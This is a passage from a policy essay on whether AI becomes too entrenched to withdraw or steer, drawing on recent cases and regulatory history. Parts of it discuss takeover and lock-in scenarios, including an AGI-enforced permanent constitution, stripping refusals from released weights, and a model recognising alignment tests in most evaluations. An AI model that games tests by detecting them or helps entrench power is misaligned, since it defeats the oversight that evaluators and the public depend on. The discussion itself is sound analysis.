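Premise 1 is true only if the organisation also gives up its alternative to the AI. A hospital that uses a program only for second opinions on X-rays can manage without it. The hospital becomes dependent on the program when it dismisses radiologists because the program can read the X-rays alone.

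Premise 2 is broadly right, but the amount of notice people get also affects how disruptive and expensive withdrawal is. If the hospital had to stop using the program tomorrow, X-rays would go unread. With ten years' notice, it could train new radiologists and might have to pay for little more than their training and salaries. Britain's coal-fired power stations had nine years' notice. Anyone who says that AI has become too expensive to remove should therefore specify how quickly it would be removed.

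Premise 3 is the weakest because it equates withdrawing AI with changing it. American drivers in 1973 could not do without petrol, but their government still removed the lead from it. The hospital could make three changes, and growing dependence affects each differently.

| Change | What the hospital must do | Effect of deeper dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the supplier | Test a rival program on old X-rays and connect it to patient records | Small, while someone can still judge the results |
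| Change the design | Have the developer show which part of the image led to each finding | Small, and the change becomes more worthwhile |
| Do without AI | Recruit radiologists, who take about ten years to train from the start of medical school | Cost rises with each radiologist who leaves |

Deep integration therefore mainly threatens aims that require doing without AI. If the program misses a certain kind of tumour, a better design can solve the problem. But some people may object to any machine deciding who gets treatment. Only a return to human decisions would satisfy them, and integration makes that return more expensive.

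Some countries have fewer choices about AI than others. Herrera uses the political economist Susan Strange's idea of structural power, which is control over the conditions in which others have to act. Herrera's examples are Spain and Chile, which can adopt AI widely without controlling the finance, computing or models behind it. Such a country can switch suppliers or ban a use, but to change a design it has to persuade a foreign company, perhaps by threatening to stop buying.

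### Losing the means and losing the power

A window can close because change has become too expensive, or because the people who want it have lost the power to bring it about. Suppose 70 per cent of a country's voters want to restrict AI in public services, at a cost of 1 per cent of national income. If public services become so dependent on AI that the cost rises to 15 per cent, many of those voters will probably change their minds. Alternatively, the cost and the voters' views could stay the same, but the government might no longer have any reason to listen to them.

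A window that closes because change has become too expensive can open again if someone invents a cheaper substitute, or if people discover a harm so serious that they will pay more to stop it. Neither development helps people who no longer have any influence over decisions. Each of the late changes to electricity, petrol, ozone-destroying chemicals and coal needed someone with the power to impose it.

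People can keep the power to make a change even when it is expensive. Giving up their cars would be extremely expensive for most American households, but they can still vote, and could elect a government that would help them do it. A population could also lose its influence over its government even when the change would be cheap.

### How people might lose their influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might lose power without any AI system seizing it. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people deliberately control them, through votes and purchases, and partly because these systems need people to run. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI becomes better and cheaper than people at this work, companies and governments that keep using people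 will fall behind those that replace them with AI.

A government that depends on taxes on wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and fairly content. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI companies to a rentier state, which gets most of its revenue from a resource such as oil and so needs its citizens' consent less. Even dictators have needed soldiers and police officers, who could refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated security forces would remove that check.

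Each loss of influence could make the next more likely. People might try to use the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of that profit on lobbying and shaping public opinion. People would also have less reason to learn skills that no longer earn a living. Refusing to use AI would offer little protection, because people who refused would have to compete with those who used it.

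The comparison with oil has limits. Norway was already a democracy when it discovered its large oil fields in 1969, and its government still answers to voters. Retired people are also politically powerful in many countries, although they no longer work. Institutions can therefore protect people whose labour the state does not need. But oil never replaced Norway's officials, soldiers or judges, and retired people live among workers who expect to retire. Neither example shows what would happen if a government needed hardly anyone's labour.

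Workers' bargaining power may not fall steadily either. Suppose that 1,000 employees produce £100,000 of output a day, so a strike costs their employer up to that much each day. If AI takes over 95 per cent of the work and doesn't depend on the remaining 50 employees, a strike by them costs only £5,000 a day. But if every order has to pass through those 50 people, they can still stop all £100,000 of output. A small group could keep strong bargaining power until AI takes over the last step, and then lose it suddenly.

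Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) considers how such a loss of power could become permanent. It examines outcomes that could easily have been different but that last for much of the future. In the past, rulers died, and they could not choose the next generation's values or ensure that institutions would carry out their wishes after their death. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, might remove these limits.

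Forethought describes how a dominant government might make a constitution permanent. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then either put the AGI in charge or build every military and police robot to obey the constitution. It would keep copies of the AGI in several places so that nobody could destroy them all, and use the original copy to check whether later versions had drifted from their purpose. Leaders might not need to suppress opposition if they could design a population, most of it probably artificial, that approved of them.

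Forethought is not confident that any of this will happen. Developers cannot yet carry out the first step, because training does not reliably make models follow their developers' rules. But if researchers solve that problem, a government that wants to prevent all future change could use the solution too. Forethought says that advanced technology will let leaders prevent rebellion "unless that ability is deliberately constrained". People would have to impose those constraints while they still had the power to do so.

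### Jedlička's objection

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contain only reinforcing feedback, in which each loss of human influence leads to another. Jedlička argues that both leave out the opposite process, in which harm provokes people to organise and push back, and so remain largely technologically deterministic.

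Jedlička's historical examples of resistance include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines between 1830 and 1834. Hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training data, and union contracts that restrict AI are signs of similar resistance now. Many workers under threat today are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the Luddites were. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to follow different paths because their institutions differ, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a global and permanent loss of power.

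People may also act before the harm arrives. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect a drastic advance in AI. Their reaction might become strong enough to redirect or prevent that advance. This is the most important part of the objection, because people could resist while they still had the power to change AI's course.

The examples show that people resist, but they are weaker evidence that resistance succeeds. Jedlička acknowledges that the Luddites and the Swing rioters often had only a short-lived direct effect, and mechanical looms and threshing machines spread anyway. Hollywood's writers did much better in 2023, when a strike of almost five months won limits on studios' use of AI. But they won because the studios still needed writers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of power.

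The best reply on behalf of Kulveit and colleagues is that people may see what is happening and still be unable to stop it. Strikes, tax revolts and mutinies work only against an employer or a state that needs the people involved. Past resistance is therefore weak evidence about a society in which AI does nearly all the work. Competition also weakens resistance in any one place, because a country that restricts AI may fall behind one that does not. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security forces to hold off a revolution, but does not explain why those forces would fail.

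Jedlička also concedes that a revolt the government suppresses may strengthen the existing order for decades or even permanently, and that people may gradually lose power for a long time before unrest breaks out. If the unrest came after people had lost most of their bargaining power, Kulveit and colleagues could be right about the result even though they were wrong to expect a quiet decline.

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about timing. Jedlička's argument holds if enough people mobilise before employers and governments stop needing them. Most organisations still depend on human workers, so the evidence on whether resistance succeeds comes from a period when it should be fairly effective.

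### Five attempts to withdraw or restrict AI

Several organisations and governments have recently tried to remove an AI system or limit its use. Their experience shows that whether deep integration closes the window depends greatly on who wants the change. The open release of a model is the one case in which nobody can reverse the original decision.

| What was at stake | Who could reverse or restrict it | How fast | Main cost |
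|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | OpenAI | Within a day | Users' anger and distress |
| Claude in US military systems | Defense Department | About seven months | Moving to other models, and lost sales for Anthropic |
| Waymo cars on California freeways | State of California | At once | Slower trips, possibly more crashes |
| New data centres | Local voters | One election | Lost investment and local tax revenue |
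| Downloaded model weights | Nobody can recall every copy | Never | No price would be enough |

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users complained that they had lost a companion or a style of conversation they relied on. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore GPT-4o for paying customers. In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT again, despite further protests, after reporting that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

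Most users could adapt to losing the model, given six months and a replacement. A small minority still cared a great deal, but they couldn't run it themselves. OpenAI could remove it for everyone by changing its own service, so the decision never depended on whether users could manage the switch.

The protests also complicate Jedlička's objection, because the protesters organised to keep an AI system. Jedlička predicts that attachment to AI will create both groups that defend it and groups that oppose it, so conflict over AI may slow its withdrawal as well as its spread. A government that tried to ban AI companions could face the same anger from far more people.

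**Claude and the Defense Department.** The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic is a better test of dependence, because the military had built the company's Claude models into several of its systems. Anthropic's contract prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses, and the company refused. On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, and sooner if practical, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That set a deadline of 2 September.

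The department missed it by about a month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models. Work on the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that used Claude to sort and analyse intelligence, had moved months earlier. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean article relaying a BBC report, says the department had stopped using Claude by 5 October and attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems.

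Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that replacing Claude had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men had reason to play down any difficulty, Michael because the department had started the dispute and Sankar because Palantir sells the platform. Even so, the department replaced a deeply integrated supplier in seven months, and its delay was short for a large government computing project.

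The department kept using AI while it was removing Claude. During the removal, one official told Vincent that staff had to run any piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it to the official's office. Another official paid for Claude at home and could do in 20 minutes there what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government platform, which did not allow users to build agents or connect AI to their e-mail, so the difference does not measure the effect of losing Claude. But the platform's limits suggest that the department was still some way from the deepest kind of integration, which would have made Claude harder to replace.

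President Trump also banned Anthropic's products throughout the federal government, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, blocked both measures (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). In September the federal purchasing agency was still offering Claude to government users for $1 each, under a deal that was due to run until 31 October (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*).

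An appeals court in Washington upheld the department's own exclusion of Claude by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. Contrary to premise 3, dependence was a reason for change here, because greater reliance on Claude gave the military more to fear from a supplier that could refuse a task.

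The case also shows that customers' ability to switch suppliers easily can weaken attempts to steer AI. Anthropic wanted to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. It kept its rule and, by its own account, lost billions of dollars in business, but the department bought from its competitors instead. A law that covered every supplier would be harder to avoid than a restriction imposed by only one developer.

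**Waymo in California.** On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, as Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) reports. Its cars kept driving on city streets, where they were giving more than half a million rides a week.

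The state could act so quickly because people could still travel without the technology. Freeways still suit human drivers, most adults can drive, and passengers could take another car or a slower route. If Californians had stopped learning to drive a generation earlier, the same order might have left many of them stranded. The ban also covered only one use of the technology, so Waymo could keep operating while it worked on the problem.

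A ban can lead to deaths if the banned technology is safer than what replaces it. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers. The figure does not show how safe the cars are specifically on freeways or near roadworks. If the reduction is similar there, a long ban would cause some injuries as passengers went back to cars with human drivers, and those injuries would be less visible than a driverless car in a construction zone.

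**Votes against data centres.** Local opposition to data centres is the clearest sign of the counter-mobilisation that Jedlička expects. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures. The count is CNBC's, cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

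These voters won without going on strike and without support from Washington, so people can still obstruct AI's expansion through ordinary local politics. Their power is limited, though, because a company can often build in another town, where it may find less opposition. Most of the voters' complaints are also about how data centres affect the surrounding area, so companies might satisfy them by paying for cleaner power and using less water, without changing anything about the AI models they run there.

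Local votes can still affect AI as a whole if enough places refuse data centres. Companies would then have to build in more expensive locations or wait longer, and the shortage would slow the training and use of models everywhere. A town bears a data centre's pollution and noise but receives only a small part of the benefit, so it loses little by rejecting one. This may be why opposition has been so successful against data centres and has had much less effect on AI in offices.

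Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, anyone with suitable computers can copy them and run the model independently. The company cannot delete those copies, even if it deletes the original file. If it instead offers the model only through its own service, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, it can change or remove the model for everyone at once.

In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model only with approved researchers. About a week after Meta announced the model, someone posted the weights online. Meta asked websites to take them down, but people had already copied them widely. That July, Meta released the next version openly.

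A developer can delay releasing a model's weights, but it cannot take them back once they are released. In Arrow and Fisher's terms, waiting therefore has an option value, which is greatest when testing before release is likely to reveal a serious harm. Safety training offers limited protection after release, because people with a copy of the weights can train the model further so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

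Governments can still limit the harm from a dangerous model after its release. They can forbid cloud companies to host it, since the largest models need more computing power than most people own. They can also protect the targets. If the model is good at finding flaws in software, companies can fix those flaws, and the model becomes less dangerous over time. There may be no comparable fix for a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

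Irreversible release also has advantages. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, people who liked the model could have kept using it. A military that ran its own copy of a model would not have to worry about the supplier switching it off. An open model's users are protected from its developer because the developer can no longer control it, so whether release is a loss for steering depends partly on who would otherwise be in control.

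### How AI differs from older systems

Developers can change many AI systems far more cheaply than Britain could change its electric motors or the United States could change its cars. In April 2025 OpenAI found that an update had made GPT-4o too flattering and withdrew it within days, without having to visit users or wait for them to buy a new product. AI-written software may also make it cheaper to change supplier, even as the number of connections grows.

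Central updates, however, work only when the developer still controls the model and knows how to fix it. In late 2026 Waymo issued two safety recalls on the same day, and at the end of November it still had no remedy for one of them, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026). A central update can also spread a mistake to every user at once, or remove a safeguard as easily as add one.

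AI is also harder to replace than an electric motor because organisations increasingly use it to make decisions, such as which loan to approve or which intelligence report deserves attention. Suppose a bank tests a new model on 10,000 old loan applications, and its decisions match the old model's in 95 per cent of cases. The bank still has to work out which model was right about the other 500 applicants. Experienced loan officers could examine a sample. If the bank no longer employs any, it can only compare one model's decisions with another's, or wait to see which borrowers fail to repay, which will not show whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

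Lost skills therefore affect all three kinds of change, making it harder to do without AI, to choose a better supplier or to notice that a design needs changing. That would make Collingridge's dilemma worse, because the same process that makes withdrawal harder could also leave fewer people able to recognise a harm. Schön and colleagues see a version of this in AI's effects on the environment, listing the erosion of local and Indigenous knowledge among the harms.

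Organisations usually lose skills more slowly than they replace AI models. If 10 per cent of the people who can do a job leave each year and nobody replaces them, just under half remain after seven years and 12 per cent after twenty. An organisation could change its AI model many times in those years. At first it would still have plenty of people who could judge each new model, and experienced staff could retrain others fairly easily. After twenty years, too few people might be left to teach, and the remaining experts might have had little recent practice.

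## When to act on AI

Governments have to decide when to act on AI before they know much about its effects. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about the harm they do appears slowly and is hard to judge. Acting too early may entrench a measure that does not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which summarises research and makes no policy recommendations.

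### The evidence dilemma and Collingridge's

The evidence dilemma resembles Collingridge's dilemma of control, but the dangers are different. Collingridge thought that people who know little about a technology's effects cannot justify controlling it, whereas Bengio and colleagues fear that governments will control it anyway and adopt a wrong rule that is hard to undo. Collingridge objected to waiting because the technology becomes hard to change, while Bengio and colleagues worry that people may be hurt in the meantime.

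A technology can therefore pose the evidence dilemma without ever becoming entrenched. Suppose an AI tutor teaches thousands of children a faulty method of arithmetic for two years before anyone notices, and the developer then fixes it in a day. The fix would have been just as easy at any earlier point, but it came after the children had learned the wrong method.

Collingridge attributed early ignorance about a technology mainly to its social effects not having happened yet. With AI, some of the missing evidence already exists, but only the developers have it. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers often keep private what data they trained a model on, what safety problems they found and how it performed in internal tests. Developers also have more capable models than the public can use. A disclosure law could reduce this kind of ignorance fairly quickly, without anyone having to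 predict AI's social effects.

Tests before release are a poor guide to what happens afterwards, so better access would not be enough. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. These models still scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models.

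### The case for acting early

One argument for early action comes from complexity theory, the study of systems whose many parts interact in ways that are hard to predict. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) argues that intervention can become less effective the longer it is delayed. For example, closing a border works best before a disease has crossed it, when officials know least about the disease. A flaw in an AI model could spread similarly, because many products rely on the same few models and AI systems are increasingly connected to one another.

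Kolt and colleagues add that the costs of delay often multiply, while the costs of early action only add up. Suppose a first test suggests that a program connected to a city's water and power supplies may be faulty, and a full study will take ten weeks. Safeguards that would prevent all damage in the meantime cost £20,000 a week, or £200,000 in total. A real fault would do £50,000 of damage a week, or £500,000 in total, so the safeguards are worth buying if the chance of a fault is above 40 per cent. That threshold stays the same however long the study takes.

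If the damage instead starts at £1,000 in the first week and doubles weekly as the fault spreads, it reaches about £1 million in ten weeks. The safeguards are then worth buying if the chance of a fault is above 20 per cent. With a 20-week study, the damage would exceed £1 billion, and a one in 2,600 chance of a fault would be enough to justify the safeguards.

These figures depend heavily on when the spread would stop, since nothing doubles for ever. Kolt and colleagues suggest looking at how closely an AI system is connected to others, because acting quickly matters much less for a program that works in isolation. Their argument also implies that some measures come too late to be worth taking. If thousands of people have already downloaded a dangerous model, banning its publication achieves little, though a developer can still withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers.

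A second argument concerns the speed of AI research. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI may soon automate AI research and that its abilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control. They wrote that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace. They wanted to make slowing down possible, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

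In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve AI's abilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he thinks developers can build it safely.

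Others want to pause AI research now. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, favours a pause as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). If China refused, Lifland would support resuming research, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead. According to Mowshowitz (2026, *Quickly, There’s No Time*), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

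In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and argues that the driver must stop, not just slow down. Slowing down works if the driver will see the edge in time to brake. Amodei's position therefore requires that tests, incidents or research give enough warning of danger, and Häggström thinks they won't.

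### The case for waiting

The American policy analyst Adam Thierer defends the opposite approach, which he calls permissionless innovation. He argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to restrict one should first make a strong case that it will do serious harm. He expects people to adapt by trial and error, as they have in the past, and prefers to deal with specific harms as they appear.

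The best reason for this default is that regulators cannot foresee benefits any better than harms. They also have a reason to be too cautious, because the victims of a harmful medical program they approve can complain, while nobody can identify the patients that a useful program they blocked would have saved. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to change society, which also supports waiting because slow change would leave time to adjust.

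Thierer's approach works well when harm is quick, visible and easy to reverse. It worked badly for leaded petrol, whose defenders also demanded proof of harm. The approach also relies on victims being able to get compensation. Bengio and colleagues report that this is uncertain for AI, because harm is hard to trace to a particular design choice and several companies may share responsibility for one product.

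The companies' positions only partly follow their interests. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly accepted Amodei's call in September, though slower progress could reduce their sales. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, had dissented two days earlier, as Parekh (2026) recounts in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. A leading company may also gain from rules that slow its rivals, so its support for regulation is not good evidence that the regulation is wise.

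### Rules can become entrenched too

The wrong rule can be as hard to remove as the wrong technology. Companies spend money complying with it, lawyers and auditors build careers on it, and other laws refer to it. An 1882 law hampered London's electricity supply for decades.

AI rules can also go out of date quickly. Some governments decide which models need the strictest treatment by how much computing power developers used to train them. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ calculations. This approach seemed reasonable when bigger training runs were the main way to improve a model. Developers have since found that they can also improve results by using more computing power each time a model answers a question, which a training threshold doesn't count. The European Commission can change the number without a new law, but replacing training as the basis for the rule would be harder.

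A government that makes its AI rules easy to correct also has to accept that its successors may repeal them. Kolt and colleagues compare four AI frameworks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls its voluntary guidance a living document and reviews it regularly. China labelled its 2023 rules for generative AI interim. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave federal agencies wide discretion, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act is much harder to repeal, although officials can amend some of its provisions and the technical standards that support it.

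### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft sorted AI systems by risk, from unacceptable to limited, and had no chapter on general-purpose models. These are hard to sort by risk because the same model can write a poem, screen job applicants or find flaws in software. The Council and the Parliament added a chapter on these models during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), and the EU published the final law in July 2024.

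The long negotiations had an advantage here. If the EU had passed the law in 2022, it would have had to amend it almost immediately. Because the law was still a draft, legislators could correct it easily.

The rules for high-risk systems caused more trouble. A company that follows official European technical standards is presumed to comply with these rules, but the standards had to be written first. In May 2023 the Commission asked two standards organisations to write them by April 2025. The organisations missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In mid-2026 the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were late. The first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026.

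| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on the most harmful uses | February 2025 | In effect |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | In effect |
| Most other rules, and the start of enforcement | August 2026 | In effect |
| Further bans added by the 2026 law | None | In effect since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in the Act | August 2026 | December 2027 |
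| High-risk AI in products that already have safety laws | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The high-risk rules will therefore take full effect seven years after the Commission proposed them. The rules for general-purpose models, which legislators added later, have applied since 2025. One reason they applied sooner is that the Commission pointed developers to a code of practice instead of waiting for standards, which it still had not requested for these models by October 2026. The code is quicker but weaker, since a company that follows it does not get the same presumption of compliance as one that follows a standard.

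The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the 2026 law mostly gave the EU more time. If so, moving the Act's deadlines was easier than reconsidering its requirements, as one would expect of an entrenched rule. But the 2026 law also changed some of the Act's substance. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* notes that it simplified the duties of smaller organisations and added restrictions on non-consensual sexual deepfakes and AI-generated images of child abuse.

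The EU's experience shows that passing a law early doesn't guarantee that its rules will be in force early. The gap between the two may depend on technical work that attracts little attention. It is still unclear whether acting early was a mistake, because nobody can tell how well the high-risk rules work until they apply.

### How long institutions take

International agreements take longer still. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. Experts now have two years to write them, and the governments have not decided whether the rules will be legally binding (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, November 2026). Meanwhile, the Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to be operating by 1 October 2027 (DefenseScoop, *Internal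 Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, December 2026), more than a year before the experts' deadline.

The US Congress is considering three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how quickly AI's abilities grow. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) points out that most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, they would start around the end of 2028. Frontier developers are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another and release new models several times a year, so the evaluators would be examining models very different from those Congress had debated.

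Governments can act much faster when they already have the power to do so, because creating a power usually takes longer than using it. California barred Waymo's cars from freeways without passing a new law. Parekh writes that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days.

This suggests separating two decisions that people often treat as one. A government can create the power to inspect or block models now, while it knows little, and decide whether to use that power once it knows more. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wanted something similar. The danger is that officials will use the power for the wrong reasons. Amodei supports letting the government block dangerous models, but only through a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland also supports a power to block them but thinks disputed judgements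 are unavoidable, because the science of measuring these risks is immature.

### Anthropic's delay

A company can slow down without waiting for a law. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Pretraining is the first main stage of training, when a model learns from a huge amount of data. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei explained that Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision (reproduced in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026).

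Amodei called six weeks very substantial in such a close race. But in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so much of the progress that would have gone into its model in November can still go into it in January.

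The project expects more from waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to improve the next one. Amodei proposed a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted 14 days as an experiment.

| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait after every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
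| 60- to 90-day wait after every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 15 per cent cap on computing for capabilities research | Very rapid AI progress driven by AI itself | About 1 year |

The last estimate is a rough one from Larsen and Dean (2026), *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They propose limiting the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable, and moving the rest to uses such as serving customers and safety research. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is longer than the wait because the wait recurs with each new model, but it is still far short of the extra year or two Amodei hopes to gain. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so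 their result is not an independent check. Anyone who doubts that AI will soon automate AI research should also doubt the figures in the table.

Anthropic wanted better security before it started training, so its delay should also be judged by the security improvements it allows rather than by its length. Six weeks may be enough to fix particular weaknesses. The theft of a model's weights, like their publication, cannot be reversed, so it matters that the security work comes first. The delay does much less for society as a whole, because it gives regulators almost no extra time and does not bind Anthropic's competitors.

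### Commitments triggered by tests

Instead of choosing between acting now and waiting, a government or company can decide in advance what it will do if a test reveals a certain danger. Bengio and colleagues call these decisions if-then commitments. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This reversed the rule that the makers of leaded petrol had wanted, under which action would wait for proof of harm.

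Such commitments address the lack of knowledge early on, since people can agree on a response before they know whether they will need it. They also shorten the response time, but the trigger has to leave enough time for the response:

trigger score = dangerous score − monthly rise × months needed to respond

Suppose a model that scores 80 on a test could help a novice make a weapon, and the best models' scores rise by 2 points a month. If new safeguards take six months to build, work must start when a model scores 68. If a law is needed and takes 18 months, work must start at 44. Faster progress would lower both thresholds. A low threshold causes more false alarms, because many models that score 44 will be harmless and some may never get near 80.

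If-then commitments fail when nobody thought to test for the danger, as would have happened with smog in 1908. They can also fail when a model recognises the test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in one UK government evaluation, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96 per cent of cases. This makes a good result less reassuring, though it does not prove that the model behaved better than it would have otherwise. Most commitments are also voluntary. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and a company can usually rewrite its own trigger when a competitor gets ahead.

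### Expiry dates and reviews

An expiry clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, while a review clause only requires them to reconsider it. Both address the risk that an early rule will prove wrong and become entrenched, but neither makes the technology itself easier to change.

An expiry clause is stronger because the rule ends if legislators do nothing, but American experience shows that such a clause can still let a rule last too long or end it too soon. Sixteen surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act of 2001 were due to expire, and Congress later made fourteen of them permanent. The federal assault weapons ban expired in 2004 because Congress did not renew it, whether or not it was working. Companies may also delay complying with a rule they expect to lapse.

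A fixed review date suits AI poorly because nobody knows how far the technology will have moved by then. Legislators could instead require a review after a specific event, such as a serious incident or the introduction of a new way of training models. Kolt and colleagues note that the existing frameworks do not specify what information should lead to a revision. They consider this partly an advantage, since a precise list would leave out whatever nobody had foreseen. A sensible law might set a latest date for review and allow an earlier one for any good reason.

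### Incident reports

Incident reporting requires companies to tell a regulator, and sometimes the public, when their AI systems cause harm or nearly do. It helps regulators learn from real use and see patterns that no single company would notice. Unlike test triggers, it also works for dangers that nobody predicted.

Incident reporting usually alerts regulators only after someone has been harmed, and companies may fail to report. Suppose an AI system seriously misleads one user in 10,000 and companies report a tenth of these cases. A regulator would receive one report for every 100,000 users on average, and might need several before taking the problem seriously. Slow harms, such as a student gradually losing the ability to write without AI, may produce no incidents at all.

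### Staged approval in Utah

Staged approval lets people use a technology on a small scale and loosens the restrictions as evidence accumulates. On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026) reports that the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

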